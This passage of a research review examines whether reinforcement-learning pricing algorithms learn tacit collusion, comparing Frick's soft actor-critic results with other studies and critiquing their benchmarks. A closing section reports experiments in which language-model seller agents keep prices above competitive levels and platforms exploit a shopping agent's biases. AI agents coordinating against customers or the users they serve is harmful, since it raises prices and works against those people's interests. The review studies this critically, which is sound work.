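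Collusion is harder with more firms, because each firm has more to gain from undercutting the others. In the December 2025 version, the mean profit gain fell to about 25% with three soft actor-critic agents, and Frick found equilibrium play in 30% of sessions. Learning took about as long as with two agents. With four agents, profits were even lower, and it took about 100,000 periods for punishment to make a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable. Frick also mentions preliminary results for a market where firms take turns setting prices, though the paper doesn't present the data. Equilibrium play seems to be much more common in that market and profits higher, over a similar number of periods.

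Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's recent experience. It reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, ten times faster than soft actor-critic, and was far more profitable. But its agents charged high prices whatever the rival did, so they didn't punish price cuts.

These agents aren't colluding under the definition of tacit collusion, although their customers pay much more than those of the soft actor-critic agents. A profit gain of 80% corresponds to both firms charging about 1.74. A competitor that understood what was going on could charge 1.59 instead and earn about 8% more in every period. Whether such prices would last in a real market depends on whether a competitor does this. The result appears only in a footnote, but it is probably the paper's clearest demonstration that fast learning and high profits don't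 imply collusion.

### From "reliably" to 36%

Frick's thesis had reported much stronger results from an earlier version of the algorithm. The agents in its representative experiment reached a profit gain of roughly 80% after about 5,000 periods. Most sessions ended above 80%, and none ended below 65%. Frick concluded that the agents "reliably" cooperate.

The thesis's deviation tests were also more convincing. Without discounting, the share of unprofitable price cuts rose from 3.5% after 10,000 periods to 88% after 50,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, it rose from 1% to 79%. Prices were already high at 10,000 periods, so agents couldn't pass just by pricing competitively. Nearly all failed at first and most passed later, as one would expect if agents were learning to punish.

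The thesis also tested other deviations, after 70,000 periods. Here the results need more care:

- A cut to the Bertrand-Nash price was unprofitable in 93% of cases. This is informative, because at a price of 1.74 such a cut would raise profit by about 3% in the first period.
- A cut to marginal cost was unprofitable in 98% of cases, but an agent that sells at cost gives up a whole period's profit. That alone is 5% of its discounted total, and the median loss was 6.2%. Most of the loss would have occurred without any reaction from the rival.
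- A rise to the monopoly price was unprofitable in 85% of cases. Raising the price above a cheaper rival's usually loses money immediately, so this isn't good evidence of punishment either.

The thesis and the later paper use the same market but different settings. In the thesis, the agents used the lower of the two critics' estimates, kept only the latest 20,000 records and had a much lower actor learning rate. Those differences may explain the gap. In the later paper, Frick reports that changing the settings mainly affects how many sessions reach a Nash equilibrium, while supracompetitive profits and punishment still appear. If so, the 36% applies to one configuration and isn't a general rate of collusion for soft actor-critic agents.

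Frick's 2023 draft, *Convergence Rates and Collusive Outcomes of Pricing Algorithms*, used the word "reliably", but the December 2025 abstract did not. By October 2026, Frick was treating both reliability and speed as open questions and wrote only that the algorithms "can converge" to a collusive outcome.

### How long 50,000 periods would take

If prices change once an hour, 50,000 periods last almost six years. That is about three times as long as the couple of years over which margins rose in the study of German petrol stations, though Frick argues that the two are comparable. It is still closer than the century that Q-learning would need. The thesis had equated 40,000 hourly periods with about a year, which made the match look better, but they last more than four and a half years.

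The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes during those years. Frick notes that the simulations have no random demand, no changes in costs, and no firms entering or leaving the market. Frick also assumes that both firms have already committed to learning algorithms, and doesn't examine whether either would do better with something else. Frick acknowledges that focusing on the sessions that converge may overstate how common collusion would be.

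Frick also leaves open whether real pricing software learns by this kind of trial and error. In the thesis, Frick was more sceptical and thought that firms probably don't use reinforcement learning, because a firm that can estimate its own demand has better methods, some of which might reach high prices sooner.

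## Whether the result holds for other markets, rivals and AI agents

Frick's mean profit gain of about 30% doesn't seem to depend on the details of the algorithm. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) ran a more standard soft actor-critic in the same logit market and measured a profit gain of 29% in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents discounted future profits at 0.99 per period, used the default learning rate of 0.0003 and played for 200,000 periods. They charged about 1.57 on average, and Frick's profits correspond to a price of about 1.56.

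Deng and colleagues didn't check whether punishment supported these prices. They classified each session by its prices over the last 10,000 periods. A session counts as dispersed if the two firms' prices differ on average by more than 20% of the gap between the Bertrand-Nash and monopoly prices. Otherwise it counts as collusive if the average price is more than 5% of that gap above the Bertrand-Nash price, and as competitive if it is lower. Two agents that both charge 1.50 in the logit market therefore count as colluding, although the best undercut would raise a firm's profit by only 0.1%. Frick at least tested how the rival responds to a deviation.

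### Other markets

Deng and colleagues also tried two markets where the products are identical and cost nothing to make. In the standard Bertrand market, the cheaper firm serves every customer, and firms with equal prices split them. In the Bertrand-Edgeworth market, neither firm can sell more than 0.6 units, when total demand at a price of zero is 1, so the more expensive firm can pick up leftover customers. The monopoly price in both markets is 0.5. These are the results for soft actor-critic, over 50 sessions per market:

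| Market | Competitive | Collusive | Dispersed | Mean profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bertrand | 0% | 84% | 16% | 49% |
| Bertrand-Edgeworth | 0% | 98% | 2% | 62% |
| Logit | 12% | 80% | 8% | 29% |

The standard Bertrand result is harder to dismiss as a small error than the logit result. The agents' average price was about 0.19. If both firms charge that price, either can nearly double its profit by charging slightly less, whereas the best undercut from 1.56 in the logit market raises profit by less than 1%. So the agents either punished undercutting or failed badly at learning to compete. Failure is plausible because a firm's profit jumps at its rival's price, and the critics are smooth functions that tend to blur such a jump. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents compete more often in the logit market because its profit function is smoother.

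The 98% for the Bertrand-Edgeworth market is probably misleading, because the benchmark looks wrong. Deng and colleagues put the Bertrand-Nash price at zero. But under their demand formula, if the rival charges zero and sells its full 0.6 units, a firm can charge 0.20, sell 0.20 units to the remaining customers and earn 0.04, about a third of the monopoly profit. A price of zero therefore isn't an equilibrium. In the equilibrium implied by the same formula, firms randomise between prices of about 0.07 and 0.20. All of those prices are above the 5% threshold of 0.025 and so count as collusive, which would explain why none of the algorithms in the study ever counted as competitive in this market. The soft actor-critic agents' average price of 0.24 is still above the competitive range, but with the corrected benchmark their profit gain falls from 62% to about 44%.

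Demand in these markets never changes. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, added random demand shocks and tested a related algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Like soft actor-critic, DDPG has an actor and a critic and can choose any price within a range, but its policy is deterministic and it explores by adding noise to the price. Large, persistent shocks to the appeal of each product raised the Bertrand-Nash price in the logit market from 1.47 to 1.91. The DDPG agents' average price fell from 1.72 to 1.65, so they charged less than the competitive price.

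The shocks had no such effect in a Hotelling market, where buyers live along a line between the two firms and prefer the nearer one. The competitive price stayed the same there, and the profit gain rose from 51% to 65%. The sessions lasted only 10,000 periods, so the agents in the logit market may have had too little time to adapt. But the result shows that an agent's prices can be above the competitive level in a stable market and too low in a volatile one, even if they change little.

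### A rival with a fixed rule

A firm can also write a pricing rule that makes high prices the best choice for a rival that learns. Researchers tested this in a market with prices from 1 to 50. The firm with the fixed rule responded to the learning agent's price halfway through each period. When both firms charge the same price, they earn the most at 33. In the first version, the rule matched a price of 33 and undercut every other price by 1, which let the learning agent earn slightly more by competing than by charging 33. The researchers tried soft actor-critic and a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Soft actor-critic learned to compete, while the deep Q-network tended to charge 33.

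In the second version, the rule still matched 33 but otherwise kept its own price between 10 and 20. Refusing the offer now meant a lasting price war, so accepting it became more profitable. The deep Q-network did well in this version, so the fixed rule could push a learning agent into collusion. Soft actor-critic tended to keep undercutting and missed the higher profit.

The same experiments included a rival that charged one fixed price whatever the agent did. Such a rival can't punish a price cut, and the best reply is to undercut it slightly. Soft actor-critic instead drifted towards the top of the permitted price range, apparently because the entropy bonus outweighed the profits. So soft actor-critic can charge high prices even when its rival is unable to collude.

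### Do more capable learners collude more?

Calvano and colleagues' conjecture was about speed. Whether more capable learners also collude *more* is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it.

Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two deep Q-networks with an average-reward objective in the logit market. Profits began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and the profit gain reached 63% after 100,000. Hettich's own Q-learning agents reached 67% but took a million periods. When Hettich forced one deep Q-network to charge the Bertrand-Nash price for one period, its rival lowered its price in the next period, and prices were close to their old level within five periods. The forced cut was unprofitable on average. Hettich reports averages over 50 sessions, so it isn't clear how many individual pairs would pass Frick's test.

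Sravon and colleagues also found the most collusion among the more advanced algorithms. In the logit market without shocks, DDPG had a profit gain of 46%, a version of the deep Q-network 42% and Q-learning 36%. I wouldn't

 read much into this ranking, because at the end of the 10,000 periods the Q-learning agents were still pricing at random about 22% of the time. The DDPG result is also hard to interpret as coordination. If both firms had steadily charged the DDPG agents' average price of 1.72, the profit gain would have been about 76%, so their prices probably differed from each other or kept moving.

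*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports the opposite result. In the logit market, Q-learning agents had a profit gain of about 60%, deep Q-networks about 10% and proximal policy optimisation about zero. The study did not test soft actor-critic. It cites a 2024 paper by Abada and colleagues, who argue that insufficient exploration was a major cause of the collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. If that is right, algorithms that explore better should compete more.

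The disagreement is sharpest for deep Q-networks. Hettich's had a profit gain of 63%, and those in the 2024 study by Deng and colleagues had 7%, in the same logit market with 15 permitted prices and a memory of one period. Several differences in design could explain the gap:

- **The choice of settings.** Deng and colleagues fixed one agent at the Bertrand-Nash price and chose the settings with which the other agent reached that price fastest. This selects for agents that quickly learn to compete with a rival that never responds. Hettich searched over learning rates and buffer sizes and kept a combination whose profit gains were comparable to those of Q-learning. Each search favoured the kind of result that the study went on to report, though Hettich says that reasonable changes to the settings made little difference.
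- **The objective.** Hettich's agents maximised average profit, while Deng and colleagues' discounted future profits. Hettich compared the two objectives against a fixed rule that matches its rival's last price and punishes undercutting. The average-reward agent learned smoothly and ended up close to the best reply, while the discounting agent's profits kept oscillating.
- **The replay buffer.** Hettich found that agents with small buffers priced near the Bertrand-Nash level, because their training data changed too quickly for them to learn the rival's strategy.

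Whether agents maximize discounted or average reward seems to matter less for soft actor-critic, since Deng and colleagues' discounting agents earned about as much as Frick's average-reward agents. The choice could still affect how the agents punish, but Deng and colleagues didn't test that.

Deng and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation. A Q-learning agent updates its values immediately after each experience, so it can quickly settle on a profitable high price. A deep Q-network trains on randomly drawn old records, which breaks up the sequence of events and makes high prices harder to stabilise. But training on old records can't prevent collusion on its own, because Hettich's deep Q-networks also trained this way and learned to punish.

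Proximal policy optimisation is an even clearer example of one algorithm producing very different results. In the logit market, the continuous-price version in Deng and colleagues' 2024 study had a profit gain of −1%, while Frick's version exceeded 80%. Deng and colleagues attribute the algorithm's low prices to the way it explores. It therefore makes little sense to rank algorithms by how much they collude without also stating their settings.

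The results also depend on what the agents observe. Hettich replaced the list of last period's prices with their average, minimum and maximum, and the profit gain with three firms rose from 30% to 57%. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, summarised eight periods of prices in four variables: each firm's price level, the direction of the rival's recent price change and how long that change had lasted. Deep Q-networks with this information charged 1.646 on average, 11.75% above the Bertrand-Nash price. When a rival cut or raised its price, they did the same.

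Banerjee also tested whether punishment was keeping prices up. In a second version of the market, a firm that undercut its rival by enough gained a group of customers committed to buying from it for a while, so it lost less when the rival retaliated. A forced price cut that had been unprofitable became profitable, and agents trained in this market charged only 6.23% above the Bertrand-Nash price. This is better evidence of tacit collusion than a price path alone, because weakening the punishment lowered the price. However, Banerjee's agents could choose only among six moves relative to the rival's price, such as matching it, undercutting it or following it upwards. These moves gave them much of a reward-punishment scheme in advance, while a soft actor-critic agent has to discover one from raw prices.

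### Rivals that learn differently

The simulations by Frick and by Deng and colleagues paired soft actor-critic agents with copies with the same settings. Competing firms are less likely to use identical software, and experiments with other algorithms suggest that this difference matters.

Hettich paired a deep Q-network with a Q-learning agent, which learns more slowly. After 100,000 periods, the deep Q-network was undercutting its rival and earning more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-learning agent earned roughly the Bertrand-Nash profit. After a million periods, the Q-learning agent had caught up, and the two colluded about as much as identical agents did. The difference in learning speed delayed collusion but did not prevent it, though in practice a delay of 900,000 periods may have the same effect as preventing it.

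In their 2025 study, Deng and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents for a million periods, froze their policies and then let a deep learner compete against one of them. The deep learners settled at prices of about 1.6, while the frozen agents stayed at about 1.75 to 1.8, and the deep learners' profits were mostly above the monopoly level. Undercutting would not have been this profitable against a policy that reliably punished it, so the result supports den Boer and colleagues' suspicion that many high-priced Q-learning policies are exploitable. It is weaker evidence about rivals that keep learning, since the frozen agents could not adapt to their losses.

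Soft actor-critic also competed against a different algorithm, a deep Q-network, in the market with prices from 1 to 50. The two took turns learning, each for 50,000 periods while the other's policy stayed fixed. Each quickly found good replies to the other, but neither gained a lasting advantage and their policies never settled into an equilibrium.

Adding learning agents makes collusion harder. In Hettich's simulations, the profit gain fell to 30% with three deep Q-networks and below 20% with more, and it had disappeared by seven. But when the third firm copied the lowest price from the previous period, the two deep Q-networks still reached a profit gain of 73%. A fixed rule doesn't change while the other agents learn, so the risk of collusion may be higher than the number of firms suggests if only two of them use learning algorithms.

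### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is the study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which also supplied Frick's hourly price changes. Deng and colleagues summarise it as finding that algorithmic pricing has raised the stations' average margins by 9% since 2017. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software merely helped a station predict demand, margins should rise even when the neighbouring station didn't use it. The pattern therefore suggests that the effect depends on how the programs interact.

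Higher margins don't show what the programs had learned. Banerjee notes that the software used deep learning, but this only describes the type of model. A deep network might learn prices by trial and error, as soft actor-critic does, or it might predict demand for a pricing rule that a person wrote. Either could produce higher margins, as could agents that never learned to undercut. Deng and colleagues conclude that nobody has direct evidence of algorithms colluding on their own in a real market.

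### AI agents that act for people

Pricing simulations also add to a broader worry that AI agents acting for different people might tacitly cooperate against those people's interests. The pricing agents are an imperfect example, because their collusion benefits the firms that run them and harms the firms' customers.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market where customers also have an agent. This shopping agent chooses among six sellers on a platform and has biases that researchers have measured in language models, such as a preference for products near the top of a list. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning to maximise their own profits. Over 100 sessions of 20,000 rounds, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37% compared with a fair market when both learned, and by 27% when only the platform did.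 It rose by almost 10% when only the sellers learned. The platform learned to sell the top positions, which made it profitable for low-quality sellers to buy them and manipulate their product descriptions.

Affonso calls this tacit collusion, but no party in the simulation holds back for fear of punishment. The platform and the sellers each gain by exploiting the same weakness. The shopping agent doesn't cooperate with them either, since it follows a fixed formula and never learns. The simulation does show that an agent can serve its user badly without intending to, if the other parties learn how it chooses.

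Keppo and colleagues tested language models as the sellers. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand function. A written prompt told each agent how far ahead to maximise its profit. "Patient" agents had a long horizon and "myopic" ones a short one:

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
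| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two myopic language models | About 0% |
| One patient and one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient language model and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

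The pairs with a Q-learning agent never reached sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible signals, because a Q-learning agent can't interpret the pricing patterns a language model uses to try to establish cooperation. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 periods are far too few for Q-learning. Hettich's mixed pair succeeded only in the million-period runs. The agent that had stopped learning couldn't adapt to a new partner.

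Differences between agents didn't always prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices ended up 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. They measure collusion by whether prices are stable and high, and they say their experiments can't identify why the models price as they do. The models' written reasoning often mentions avoiding a price war, which is suggestive, but that reasoning may not be what determines their prices.

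A language model reasons from text, and its training data include textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly. It isn't trained on pricing rewards, which are all a soft actor-critic agent learns from. The high prices that language models set against each other, and their failure to collude with Q-learning agents, therefore don't confirm or refute Frick's result.
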